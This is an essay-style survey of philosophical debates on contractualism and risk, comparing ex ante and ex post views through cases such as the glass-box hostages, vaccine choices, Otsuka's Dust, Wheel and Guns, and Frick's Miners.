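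Frick would reply that the hostages' guardians all favour the killing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that a guardian's approval matters only as a guide to what is good for the child, and an informed guardian is a better guide. Suppose Teresa knew that the medicine would fail Bill, while his guardian believed the odds were even. She could hardly justify herself to Bill by pointing to his guardian's approval. In Glass Box Villain we know that if the guardians were fully informed, 25 would ask for the single shot and one would beg us not to allow it. We don't know which guardian would object, but contractualists would side with that guardian, whoever it was.

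The argument does not challenge the ex ante view of choices for one person, such as Ann's, or of cases in which everyone will share the same fate. It does bear on public policy. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should not advise a test that is likely to be bad for her. They think officials must also consider how those who end up worst off will fare, and so may have reason to spend money on making screening safer even if each woman would expect to gain more from other services.

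A defender of the ex ante test can reject the third step, much as Frick answers Rüger's similar principle, by holding that our ignorance is morally relevant. We would owe Zeta something if we knew about her, but it does not follow that we owe it to her before we know. Another reply treats each person's chance as part of what she receives, so that an outcome is less unfair if the victim had a good chance of escaping than if she had none. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that, if this is right, full information might favour the risky medicine, but they hold that an unrealised chance does not make up for lost well-being. The reply seems particularly weak for the glass boxes, where the victim had a chance of escaping only relative to other people's ignorance.

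The dispute is connected to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Rüger discusses in his thesis. Suppose that individuals and whoever chooses for the group all maximise expected value, and that the group's choice is impartial and respects the ex ante Pareto principle. Harsanyi proved that the group's options must then be ranked by total well-being. Ex ante contractualists accept the Pareto principle, so to avoid becoming utilitarians they must deny that choices for a group should maximise expected value. Their test conflicts with that assumption. Suppose three patients need a medicine and there are two doses. Whoever loses a random draw, the result is no better or worse than if we had left out Ann, so an expected-value maximiser would be indifferent between the draw and leaving her out. The ex ante test favours the draw, because being left out for certain gives Ann a complaint worth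 two-thirds of a dose, whereas the draw lowers each of the others' expected share by a third of a dose. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi on similar grounds of fairness.

Fleurbaey has also proved a version of the theorem that replaces expected value with a weaker requirement, much like the Principle of Full Information. Anyone who accepts both this requirement and the Pareto principle must add up well-being. Frick rejects the requirement, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the Pareto principle, and utilitarians accept both.

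### Tiny risks and many headaches

Alastair Norcross argued for aggregation from the fact that people sensibly run tiny risks of death to avoid minor pains. Dougherty (2013) summarises the argument in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because with the risk about five would die and there is less than a one per cent chance that nobody would. It is better that the five million run this risk than that each has a headache for a day, since anyone would run such a risk by driving to the pharmacy for a painkiller. So one death is better than five million headaches.

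Contractualists can resist this argument at different steps. The ex post contractualist denies that the risk is better than the headaches, because she considers the people who will die on the way to the pharmacy. The ex ante contractualist cannot deny this, since each person's prospect is better with the painkiller. She must deny that we should let one person die to remove the risk from five million. On her view, one certain death is a complaint of 10 and a one-in-a-million risk is a complaint of 0.00001, so she would rescue the one person and accept about five deaths. If she lets other principles take over when enough deaths are expected, as Frick does, she prefers removing the risk to saving the one person, curing the headaches to removing the risk, and saving the one person to curing the headaches. These preferences form a cycle, so she needs a further rule for choosing when all three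 options are available.

Dougherty reconstructs the argument without ranking outcomes as better or worse, because many opponents of aggregation distrust such rankings. He imagines someone who has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. A reliable antidote will save her life but leave the headache. A second antidote will almost certainly cure both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing.

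1. You may give her the chancy antidote.
2. If you may do this once, you may do it for any number of people, one after another.
3. If you do it for enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about some distribution of harms and benefits, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
5. You may therefore cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one person's life.

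Derek Parfit would probably have rejected the second step, because he held that we should not ignore a very small chance if we are going to take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. Whether you should go home to check that you turned off the gas depends on today's risk and inconvenience, not on what you did last week. It would be different if each risk increased the next, as when every additional child makes a small lifeboat more likely to sink. Dougherty claims that we cannot keep both our tolerance of small risks and our refusal to trade a life for headaches, but he does not say which we should give up.

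An ex ante contractualist would reject the fourth step. Two distributions can look the same although only one is justifiable to everybody in advance. If you leave someone to die while you cure other people's headaches, that person had nothing to gain from your choice, whereas everyone who received the chancy antidote expected to benefit. Dougherty considers this answer and rejects it because of a further case. A billion people have taken the poison, and a giant roulette wheel will distribute vials to them at random. You can make a billion vials that save lives but leave the headaches, or a billion minus one that save lives and cure the headaches too. If a headache is worse than a one-in-a-billion risk of death, everyone's prospect is better with the smaller batch. Dougherty thinks it would still be wrong to make one vial too few.

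But it is not obvious how this differs from giving a billion people the chancy antidote one at a time. On average one person dies either way. With separate antidotes there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, and a chance that several do, whereas the wheel is certain to leave out exactly one. Caspar Hare argues that many dealings with individuals can together make up a dealing with a group. If it is right to act in each person's expected interest when we treat people separately, he thinks it is also right when we treat them all at once. On this view we should accept the smaller batch, even if doing so feels uncomfortable. Joe Horton, who devised the case of the villain and the ten billion captives, goes further. In a 2020 article, he used small risks to argue against partial aggregation, the view that many harms can together outweigh a worse one only if they are serious enough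 in comparison. He concluded that we should always add harms up.

Dougherty admits that our reactions to such cases may be unreliable, since nobody can really imagine a billion people or a one-in-a-billion risk. We also have a motive for approving of small risks, because we take them all the time. But giving them up would mean never driving a friend to the airport, serving her raw fish or kissing anyone.

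### Lotteries that end in a sacrifice

Scanlon originally objected to the ex ante view using the case of a lottery for medical experiments. Suppose a disease will kill one in every thousand people, at random, in a population of a million, and doctors can find a cure only by performing a lethal experiment on one person. If they choose someone by lot and force her to take part, everyone's risk of death falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, so nobody has an ex ante complaint.

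Frick's answer is the Decomposition Test. As Steuwer describes it, each of our actions must be justifiable to each person, even if the whole procedure was in everyone's interest when it began. We therefore divide the procedure into the stages at which someone has to act and apply the ex ante test again at each stage, using what is known by then. Suppose Dora is chosen by lot. When the doctors come for her, her prospect is 0 if they go on and 9.99 if they stop. Stopping lowers everyone else's prospect by 0.01. The doctors may not take her, so the procedure fails the test. Vaccine 2 passes, because each injection improves the prospects of the child who receives it, and the deaths that follow require no further action by anybody.

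The test also helps to explain Frances Kamm's view of two ambulance policies. Under the first, ambulances drive fast to reach hospital, and occasionally a driver cannot stop in time and kills a pedestrian. Under the second, drivers must not brake for someone in the road if braking would cost the lives of a larger number of patients on board. Each policy gives everyone a better chance of survival than having no ambulances, and the second may save the most lives. Kamm accepts only the first. Dividing the policies into stages shows that the second requires a driver to run down a person he can see, whereas a driver who merely goes fast never faces such a choice.

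Comparing complaints does not by itself forbid the driver to go on, however. The pedestrian will die if he doesn't brake, and, say, five patients will die if he does. Each person's complaint is equally strong, so if numbers break ties, as Scanlon thought, the driver should keep going. To condemn him, we have to add that killing the pedestrian is harder to justify than failing to save the patients. Contractualists can say this, since they may give more weight to harms that come about through someone's agency. But then the verdict against the driver depends on this distinction, and dividing the policy into stages only shows where it applies.

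Steuwer discusses another lottery, from a story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the South Pacific. Only one pilot in four survived his allotted missions. The commanders could have halved the number of planes and sent them with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, so that half the pilots, chosen by lot, would certainly die and the other half would certainly live. The plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but nobody adopted it. Steuwer argues that the Decomposition Test forbids it, because at take-off the commanders would be sending particular men to certain death.

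Under the formula, this depends on what else the commanders could do. If their only alternative is to return to the old missions, a doomed pilot loses a one-in-four chance of living by going, but a spared pilot would lose a three-in-four chance if the old missions resumed, so the spared pilot has the stronger complaint. If the commanders could also send the other half instead, a doomed pilot can complain of losing certain survival, and the test favours the old missions.

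Steuwer then changes the story so that all the pilots take off and nobody knows which planes carry the extra bombs. Those who find at the first target that they have none fly on to another base. Whenever anyone has to decide, every pilot now has an even chance of survival on the available evidence, so Frick's version of the test permits the plan. As with the glass boxes, it does so because nobody knows who will die. Steuwer finds the plan no less objectionable than before, and his own version forbids it because the loading has already settled who will die.

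A machine can have the same effect. James Lenman, whose cases Dougherty reports, imagines a government that holds a lottery, gives the winners a benefit and has the police kill the losers. The Decomposition Test forbids the police to act. In his second case, pressing a button sets off the lottery and an automatic mechanism kills the losers. This procedure passes because it has a single stage, at which nobody knows who will lose. An automated version of Dora's experiment would also pass, and since human doctors would have to stop after the draw, building the machine would improve everyone's prospects. In a 2019 article, Kerah Gordon-Solmon criticised contractualists' reliance on decomposition without abandoning contractualism. Queen's University describes her article as proposing a new solution based on the theory's core ideas.

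Lenman also rejects the button. He thinks we may impose a risk on someone only if our purpose leaves room for reasonable precautions on her behalf, and the purpose of a device for killing losers leaves none. A defender of the ex ante test could instead add a rule against using people. Dora's death is the means of finding the cure, whereas the deaths of the children whom Vaccine 2 fails do not help the others. The rule would forbid the experiment whether doctors or a machine carried it out. But it would not protect the hostage behind the ordinary glass, because her death does not help the other 25, who would be just as safe if the villain fired at her and missed.

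## Can contractualists judge risks by their outcomes instead?

Under the ex ante test, you had to let a villain kill a hostage in the glass boxes case because nobody could identify the victim. Ex post contractualists avoid this by giving the victim the complaint she will have once the bullet hits her. It is less clear what they should say when nobody knows whether anyone will be hurt. Steuwer finds it unhelpful to talk of judging risks by their outcomes, since people need a theory of risk when they don't know the outcome. He asks instead whether we should count the complaints of people we can identify, of people already certain to suffer, or of whoever turns out to suffer.

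### The unexploded mine

In Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's 1998 mine case, one of a hundred labourers is certain to set off a mine that only you can clear, and clearing it would give you pneumonia. Each labourer's ex ante complaint is 0.1 and yours is 1, so under the ex ante test you may leave the mine uncleared.

This result depends on the size of the workforce. With five labourers, each would have a one-in-five chance of injury and a complaint of 2, so you would have to go. With ten, each labourer's complaint equals yours, and with eleven you may stay in bed, although the mine still injures exactly one person.

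Moreau thinks the test goes wrong by treating the victim's identity as morally important. We know from the start that somebody will suffer the injury, and learning who it is would not make the injury worse or give the victim more reason to object. She therefore assigns the victim a complaint of 10, which easily outweighs your pneumonia. Under her general rule, which Rüger quotes, if we know that our choice will affect someone in a certain way, that person's complaint reflects "the full magnitude of the harm or benefit". If we don't know whether it will affect anyone in that way, each person's complaint reflects her expected harms and benefits, as on the ex ante view.

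A tiny change in probability can change which part of the rule applies. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the mine is a dud. We then no longer know that anyone will be injured, so each labourer's complaint falls to just under 0.1 and you may stay in bed. Steuwer makes the same point with a coin toss that will benefit one of two people and harm the other. If the coin might land on its edge and harm neither, the toss no longer guarantees a harm, but such a remote possibility can hardly make it easier to justify. Rüger adds that we can seldom be certain of any future event, so the first part of the rule might never apply outside philosophers' examples.

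He starts instead from an amendment that Otsuka (2015) proposed in *Risking life and limb*. We assign a complaint to whoever would suffer the harm, and discount it by the probability that nobody will suffer it. If the mine might be a dud, the complaint is 10 × 0.999999, and you still have to go out.

### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Otsuka also devised a sequence of cases that Steuwer uses to distinguish the views. A comet is carrying a pathogen that will kill millions of Americans unless the government stops it. One way of stopping it would release a hazard over Florida that would cause a man named Johnson to lose a leg. The alternatives would instead put California's forty million people at risk. If a lost leg counts as 2 points and a death as 10, roughly as in the vaccine cases, Johnson's complaint has a strength of 2 in every case.

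In Dust, the alternative is to release a cloud over California that will kill exactly one person, who has a gene that makes the dust lethal. Nobody knows who has the gene. On the ordinary ex ante view, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of death and therefore a complaint of 0.00000025, so the government should spare Johnson's leg and let the Californian die. Ex post contractualists give the victim a complaint of 10, so they choose Florida, where Johnson loses his leg.

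Steuwer also chooses Florida, but he thinks an ex ante contractualist can explain why. "The Californian with the gene" refers to the same person whatever happens after the government decides. Steuwer calls this description a rigid designator, though he uses the term loosely, since he considers only the ways things could go from the moment of choice. This person faces certain death from the dust even before anyone acts, so her complaint is 10. Steuwer calls his position objective ex ante contractualism, because it measures complaints by the chances people actually face.

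Wheel replaces the gene with an enormous roulette wheel in the sky, which will drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian. Nothing yet determines which one. Ordinary ex ante contractualists treat this case like Dust and again protect Johnson. Ex post contractualists also treat it like Dust and, like Otsuka, again choose Florida at the cost of Johnson's leg. Steuwer changes his answer from Dust and holds that the government may spin the wheel, because "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be any of forty million people, none of whom now faces more than a tiny risk.

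In Guns, each Californian has a randomly operated gun pointed at them, and each gun has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing, independently of the others. On average one person dies, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one death, 26 per cent of at least two and 8 per cent of at least three. Both ex ante views allow the government to use the guns, because each Californian's risk is the same as in Wheel. An ex post contractualist who follows Moreau's original rule must agree, because there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. An ex post contractualist who accepts Otsuka's amendment gives the potential victim a complaint of 6.3, still more than three times Johnson's.

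### Discounting the complaint of the worst-off

Guns raises the question of what to do about the second and third victims. Steuwer offers ex post contractualists a method that he calls Ex Post Discounting:

1. For each possible outcome, rank all the Californians by how strong a complaint they would have, breaking ties by some further criterion.
2. Call whoever comes first in an outcome "the worst-off Californian", whoever comes next "the second worst-off", and so on. These descriptions pick out different people in different outcomes.
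3. Assign a complaint to each position in the ranking, and discount it by the improbability that the person in that position suffers the harm.

In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 6.3, the second worst-off 2.6 and the third 0.8. In Wheel, the worst-off person has a complaint of 10 and nobody else has any. The complaints in Guns also add up to 10 across the whole ranking, because the probabilities sum to the expected number of deaths, which is one. But contractualists are not supposed to add up different people's complaints.

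Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should also want to treat Wheel and Guns alike. His condition, Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, requires that two options with the same expected number of victims of the same harm be equally hard to justify, however the harms are spread over the possible outcomes. Victor Tadros disagrees. He compares an option that is certain to kill exactly one person with an option that has a 50 per cent chance of killing one person, a 25 per cent chance of killing two and a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody. Both have an expected death toll of one, but Tadros prefers the second because he thinks we have a special reason to prevent harm that is certain to happen. Steuwer replies that this gives the second victim's death less weight merely because somebody else died too, although it is as bad for her as it would have been if she had died alone.

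Steuwer adds a case called Gas to show that the two conditions conflict. The government can release a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California, and is otherwise harmless. The expected number of deaths is again one, so Equal Treatment requires the government to treat Gas like Wheel and choose Florida. But all Californians now live or die together, so every position in the ranking has the same tiny complaint, and Ex Post Discounting favours releasing the gas.

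| | Strongest complaint, ordinary ex ante view | Strongest complaint, objective ex ante view | Strongest complaint, Ex Post Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 0.00000025 | 10 | 10 |
| Wheel | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 10 |
| Guns | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 6.3 |
| Gas | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |

These are complaints against the Californian option, and the government should choose Florida wherever the figure is above 2.

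To satisfy both conditions, ex post contractualists would have to add up forty million tiny complaints in Gas, which looks like letting the football viewers outweigh Jones. They could say that the cases differ because a small risk of death differs in kind from annoyance. Steuwer has three replies. First, if small risks of death may be added together, an ex ante contractualist can add them in Wheel too, which leaves less reason to adopt the ex post view. Second, the distinction treats expected and actual deaths differently, since many viewers' complaints could outweigh small risks that amount to one expected death, although no number of viewers could outweigh Jones. Third, suppose you can save either of two people, but saving one of them requires calling an ambulance that creates a minute risk for bystanders. If minute risks of death always counted, the risk to bystanders would have to decide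 which person you save, and Steuwer thinks it is too trivial for that.

He concludes that ex post contractualists must accept the gas and give up Equal Treatment. This weakens one of their main criticisms of the ex ante view, that it neglects victims nobody can name, because their own view neglects the expected victim in Gas.

Rüger accepts this consequence. His version of the ex post view tells us to minimise the expected strongest complaint. For each way things might turn out, we find the strongest complaint that anyone would have, multiply it by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Suppose there are two options, and d(i, s) is how much better off person i would have been under the other option if things turn out in way s. The two views then differ only in the order of the steps:

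- ex ante: the largest, over all persons i, of Σ p(s) × d(i, s)
- ex post: Σ p(s) × (the largest d(i, s) that anyone has in s)

Ex ante contractualists average over outcomes for each person and then find the person with the strongest objection, whereas Rüger finds the person with the strongest objection in each outcome and then averages over outcomes. His method also covers cases in which people face different harms. If one person might lose an arm, another her sight and a third her life, each harm may be unlikely even though somebody will almost certainly suffer a serious one.

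Rüger counts only the strongest complaint in each outcome, so he agrees with Tadros that it is better to give Ann and Bob independent 50 per cent risks of death than to make certain that exactly one of them dies. He rejects Otsuka's suggestion that each additional death should matter equally, because that would make the expected number of deaths decisive and reintroduce aggregation.

The drawback of judging risks by their outcomes is that whether a risk is permissible depends on how many people the decision covers. Steuwer imagines that a pollutant in California's water will cause everyone to lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it, but gives each person an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so there is about a 1 per cent chance that anyone there will die. If losing a finger counts for half a point and death for ten,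 the strongest complaint against using the chemical in the county is 0.11, and the county may use it. For the whole state the strongest complaint is 6.3, so the state may not. If every county is small enough, or divides the decision among smaller authorities, they may separately use the chemical on everyone in California, although the state may not.

Rüger answers a related objection from Joe Horton, who imagines that you must choose for a billion children in turn. Each child will either lose a hand or receive one ticket in a lottery that kills one child in a billion. If you were choosing for only one child, you should choose the ticket. Rüger thinks you should refuse it if you know you will be choosing for all of them, because giving every child a ticket guarantees that one will die. This answer works for a single decision-maker, but the counties choose separately. If each county had to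 take the others' choices into account, Santa Barbara's obligations to its residents would depend on what Los Angeles did.

### Whose complaint is it?

Steuwer's main argument against the ex post view concerns the person to whom we justify ourselves. He imagines the president apologising to the person who will die. She could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", or the Californian who is going to die, whoever that turns out to be. Frick thinks it matters whether we can give the first speech or only the second. Steuwer disagrees, because contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to someone, not whether anybody could deliver the justification in person. He thinks the important difference is between the second speech and the third, because before the wheel spins there is no particular person whom the third speech addresses.

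Johnson could reasonably ask for whose sake he must lose his leg. Under the ex post view nobody can ever tell him, because the government does not spin the wheel and so nobody learns who would have died. Steuwer also thinks the eventual victim in Wheel would not have been allowed to take Johnson's leg herself to avoid a one-in-forty-million risk, so she can hardly complain that somebody else refused to do it for her.

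Ex post contractualists reply that the victim is a real person even if we don't yet know who it is. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, challenges this view with two lotteries. In Fair Lottery, ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies, so there is a 99 per cent chance that somebody will die. We can either stop the draw or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. In Unfair Lottery, one man, Ted, holds all ninety-nine million tickets. Francis assumes that a broken finger is too minor to count against a nearly certain death. Ex post contractualists treat the two lotteries alike, so they must stop the draw in both.

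Suppose that Bill is the only entrant and holds one ticket. It is then plainly permissible to prevent the broken fingers, since driving someone with a broken finger to hospital creates comparable risks for pedestrians. Francis argues that the entry of millions of other people cannot strengthen Bill's claim. The same goes for each of the others, so nobody in Fair Lottery has a claim strong enough to make the fingers irrelevant. The ex post contractualist has to invent a person who faces a 99 per cent risk. It doesn't help to say that somebody has the strong claim but that it is indeterminate who, because each entrant definitely lacks it. Francis thinks ex post contractualism therefore fails to respect the separateness of persons, which was the reason for refusing to add up complaints.

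His argument sharpens Frick's objection that Clara, who chose the risky vaccine for herself, would have no complaint, although a child who died as one of a large group would. Sune Holm, who defended the ex post view in 2018, suggests removing this asymmetry by allowing that Clara may have a full complaint too. On this account, an act can be wrong because it kills someone, even if the decision to do it was right given the evidence, including the probability of a death.

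This meets Francis's challenge only in part. If Bill has a strong claim if and only if his number will come up, we still need to know what to do before the draw. If we decide by the chance that someone will die, the answer again depends on how many people enter. Holm's distinction also brings back the moral luck that James wanted to exclude, since it implies that a careful driver who kills a pedestrian has acted wrongly, while a driver who took the same care and killed no one has not.

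Steuwer's own objective ex ante view also faces a difficulty, because its answer in the mine case depends on how the labourers divide the field. If each already has a fixed strip, "the labourer on the strip with the mine" is certain to suffer the injury and you must go out. If they will draw lots for the strips after you decide, each has only a 1 per cent risk and you may stay in bed. Vaccine 2 raised the same difficulty, since he could accept it only if it failed at random. Steuwer defends the distinction by arguing that it is worse to doom someone than to give her a good chance of avoiding harm that then fails. He compares this with a lottery for a scarce good, in which losers have a weaker complaint if they really could have won.

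His view also lets him answer Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who denied that consent matters when it depends on ignorance. If the risk is objective, as with the chemical in California's water, everyone can know all the facts about herself and still want to take it. But in the gene case, one person would refuse if she knew what her body was like.

A sceptic may say that if physics is deterministic, every victim's fate is settled from the start, and Wheel is no different from Dust. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The exact force of a coin toss may settle how it lands, but nobody can choose to toss a coin with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. People can only choose to toss it, and under that description either result is possible. He thinks morality should use the descriptions under which people choose. On this view traffic deaths are matters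 of chance, whereas a lethal allergy usually is not. This makes the verdict on driving easier to defend, but it requires a distinction between facts that settle someone's fate even though nobody can detect them, like the gene, and facts that don't settle it, like the exact force of the toss.

### Driving and vaccination

The ex post view seemed to forbid driving because Bob's death outweighs everybody else's convenience. Rüger's version does not avoid this problem, since in a large city somebody is almost certain to die. Suikkanen reports Holm's answer to the parallel problem about aviation, which is that flying also saves lives and prevents other serious harms, so the victims of a ban would have complaints as strong as those of the people aircraft kill. The same is true of cars, which carry patients and food.

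This is a good argument against banning all cars or aircraft, but it doesn't justify most journeys. We could permit ambulances and medicine deliveries but forbid holiday flights. The strongest complaint against that narrower rule would be a lost holiday, so someone hit by a falling aircraft would again have the stronger complaint. Holm's answer also doesn't justify vaccines against diseases that don't kill, since refusing to vaccinate causes no deaths. He expects ex post contractualists not to share Frick's view that such vaccination is acceptable even if it is certain to kill someone.

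Suikkanen proposes a hybrid that he calls risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism. Like other ex post contractualists, he looks at people's lives after the outcome, but he lets them complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they had to live under. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to what Jones did. If it fires, Smith can object both to being killed and to the risk, and contractualists may add these objections together because they belong to one person.

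In Mass Vaccination, a child who gets Vaccine 1 is certain to end up with a paralysed leg. A luckless child who gets Vaccine 2 dies, but faced only a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Suikkanen argues that if the complaint about risk carries enough weight, the first child's combined complaint is stronger and Vaccine 2 is the right choice. He can also distinguish the luckless children from the doomed ones in Vaccine 3, because the doomed faced a much greater risk.

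Suppose a complaint about risk equals the expected loss multiplied by some weight w. On Rüger's figures, the combined complaint against Vaccine 1 is 2 + 2w and the one against Vaccine 2 is 10 + 0.01w, so Vaccine 2 should be chosen if w is above about 4. In the mine case, the injured labourer's complaint is 10 + 0.1w and yours is 1 + w, so you must clear the field if w is below 10. Any weight between about 4 and 10 therefore gives the verdicts that Frick and Moreau each wanted, while neither of their own theories gives both.

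But a weight above 4 means that a child has a much stronger complaint about having been certain to lose the use of a leg than about actually losing it. Suikkanen notes that it also means a child who dies from Vaccine 2 would have had a stronger objection to Vaccine 1, which would have saved his life. The same range of weights also doesn't permit driving for convenience. On the invented figures for Bob, his death leaves him 990 points worse off and his risk counts as a loss of 1 point, while a ban makes each neighbour certain to lose 10. If w is the weight, the neighbours have the stronger complaint only if 10 + 10w exceeds 990 + w. This requires a weight of about 109, which is large enough to permit staying in bed while the mine goes off.

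Suikkanen doesn't commit to this formula or to any particular weights. He argues that whatever the right verdicts are, some version of his view will give them. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we would have to know which risks are permissible before we could choose the weights. On aviation, he relies partly on Holm and adds that a ban would expose people to a greater risk of serious harm than flying does. If people die under either rule, the deaths roughly cancel out and even a small weight on risk can decide between the rules, but the holiday flights remain a problem.

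Alec Walen, whose proposal Rüger discusses, uses the ex post view when people's interests visibly conflict and the ex ante view when everyone should want the same option. He argues that people may waive complaints about a risk that is in their interest, as patients do when they consent to surgery. His view permits Vaccine 2 and much ordinary driving. But Steuwer points out that most large social risks benefit nearly everyone, not everyone. Steuwer thinks we may vaccinate a population even if we know that a few people, whom we can't identify, are resistant and can only lose by it. Walen would also have to explain why the rules should change when we learn who would lose and a shared risk becomes a conflict.

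Rüger doubts that the ex post view can permit everything it should without help. He considers it implausible to condemn all such activities, but is not persuaded that the benefits of convenient driving over one person's lifetime together outweigh another person's death. He finds two other responses more promising. Contractualists could let other moral reasons override complaints, such as the fact that people would have waived them, or they could accept a limited amount of aggregation. Even when we know who will suffer, he does not find it wholly implausible to let a thousand people die rather than leave a million children with one working leg each. If that is right, the ex post contractualist can choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but by the same reasoning she should also choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1 and let the thousand doomed children die.

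## Does an identified person have a stronger claim than a statistical one?

An identified victim is a particular person who we know in advance will suffer a harm. Victims are statistical when we know only how many people will suffer it, or how likely each person is to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction in 1968, observing that people would flood the post office with donations for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation to live until Christmas, but that few would give money if deteriorating hospitals slightly raised the number of preventable deaths. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, describes a dispute about AIDS in Africa that raises the same issue. Some writers would spend a limited budget on prevention, because it saves more lives than treating people who are already ill. Frick defends giving priority to the patients, partly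 because they are identified.

### Miners

Frick's main example is Miners. Jones is trapped in a mineshaft and will die unless we rescue him. The rescue would use money that could instead make the mine safer for the hundred other people who will ever work there, cutting each person's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Spending the money on safety would save two lives in expectation, but Frick argues that we should rescue Jones.

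1. A person has a stronger claim to be saved from certain death than to have a small risk of death reduced. If we could either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, we ought to save Ann.
2. Each of the hundred miners stands to gain exactly what Bob does, so none of them has a stronger claim than Bob's.
3. We may not add the miners' claims together.
4. Jones therefore has the strongest claim, and we ought to rescue him.

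If a life is worth 10 points, Jones's claim is 10 and each miner's is 0.2. Frick thinks ex post contractualists would let Jones die. On their view, he says, Jones's complaint and that of a miner who dies later are equally strong, so the greater number of expected deaths, two rather than one, decides the case. He objects that they must then think someone among the hundred has a stronger claim than Bob, although none of them has a worse prospect than Bob's.

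Rüger agrees that we should save Ann rather than Bob, but replies that ex post contractualists need not abandon Jones, because two deaths is only the average result. If each miner independently has a 2 per cent chance of being someone the safety measures would save, the measures have about a 13 per cent chance of saving nobody, a 27 per cent chance of saving exactly one person and a 60 per cent chance of saving two or more. The chance that they save exactly two is only about 27 per cent. Treating the two deaths as settled would confuse Miners with a choice between one person who will certainly die and two others who will certainly die.

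Rüger's formula, which averages the strongest complaint in each possible outcome, also favours Jones. There is an 87 per cent chance that at least one miner will die for lack of the safety measures, so the expected strongest complaint against rescuing Jones is 8.7, compared with his 10. The Miners case therefore separates the two kinds of contractualist less than Frick supposes.

Rüger also denies that adding up the miners' risks is objectionable in the way adding up headaches is. Suppose the money could instead buy a lifetime's aspirin for miners who get headaches from the stuffy air. However many miners there were, none of them would suffer anything worse than a headache. In the original case, adding more miners makes a death more likely, and whoever dies bears the whole loss. Frick can reply that, before the accident, this increased likelihood does not raise any particular miner's risk.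 This is the same disagreement as the one about lotteries.

The argument doesn't depend on knowing Jones's name. Even if we could name all hundred miners, Jones's claim would still be fifty times as strong as anyone else's, because he alone is certain to die without our help. The argument favours whoever has the most to lose in prospect. As Rüger points out, it gives no reason to favour identified people as such. That is why it couldn't justify treating Zeta differently once the glass of her box became opaque.

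### A thousand miners

Now suppose a thousand other people will work at the mine. The safety measures would save twenty lives in expectation, but each miner's claim is still 0.2 and Jones's is still 10. Under the ex ante test, we should rescue him even if there were a million miners and 20,000 expected deaths. Frick says the view "goes too far" here. He thinks that at some number of expected deaths, which might be more or fewer than twenty, we ought to let Jones die.

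As in Horton's case of the ten billion captives, Frick limits the role of contractualism. Scanlon confined his theory to what people owe to each other but thought it covered all of that subject. Frick thinks that even there we have two kinds of reason. Complaints give us what he calls reasons of equity, which favour Jones, and the effects of our actions on people's well-being give us separate reasons, which favour the thousand. When many more people would die, he thinks the reasons of well-being outweigh those of equity. Rüger calls this ad hoc. He thinks a theory is hard to test if other principles can be brought in whenever it gives the wrong answer, and he suspects that contractualism then adds little to those principles.

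If reasons of well-being depend only on total well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death, as Seth Lazar has pointed out. Frick accepts that these reasons must count the twenty deaths but not headaches. Francis argues that this part of the theory then already determines when many smaller claims can outweigh a larger one, which makes the reasons of equity redundant.

That conclusion is too strong. Reasons of equity still make a difference in the original case, where Frick would rescue one person even though two others can be expected to die as a result. It is also reasonable to hold that there is more than one kind of moral reason. But contractualism doesn't settle how many expected deaths outweigh Jones's complaint, so Frick sets the number by what seems right in each case. When he weighs well-being, he must also count a miner's 2 per cent risk as part of a death, because a loss of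 0.2 points would be smaller than the hostages' disfigurement and might be too minor to count against a life. His reasons of well-being therefore depend on how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be, and the ex ante test excludes that consideration.

Ex post contractualists also have to supplement their theory. With a thousand miners, the safety measures are nearly certain to save someone, but not guaranteed to. Rüger's formula gives Jones a complaint of 10 and the miners' side one of about 9.99999998, so on its own it still favors rescuing Jones. To favor the safety measures instead, an ex post contractualist has to let numbers break ties within each possible outcome. This is a smaller departure from the theory than Frick's, because Scanlon already let numbers break ties.

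### Partial aggregation under risk

Francis starts from partial aggregation. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, we first discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the remaining claims, which he calls relevant, and choose the option that satisfies the greater total. Enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. This method assumes that we know who will suffer what, and Francis looks for a way to use it when we don't.

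He imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of New York's eight million people. We can save either those 800 or a single Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-10,000 risk, so if we discount claims before deciding which are relevant, each New Yorker's claim is worth 0.001 against the Californian's 10. We would then discard all eight million claims and let 800 people die to save one. Steuwer is willing to defend this choice when the lottery is truly random. He thinks that describing it as letting 800 people die begs the question, because we are leaving eight million people with a small risk each. Francis replies that both descriptions are true and that letting 800 people die plainly matters.

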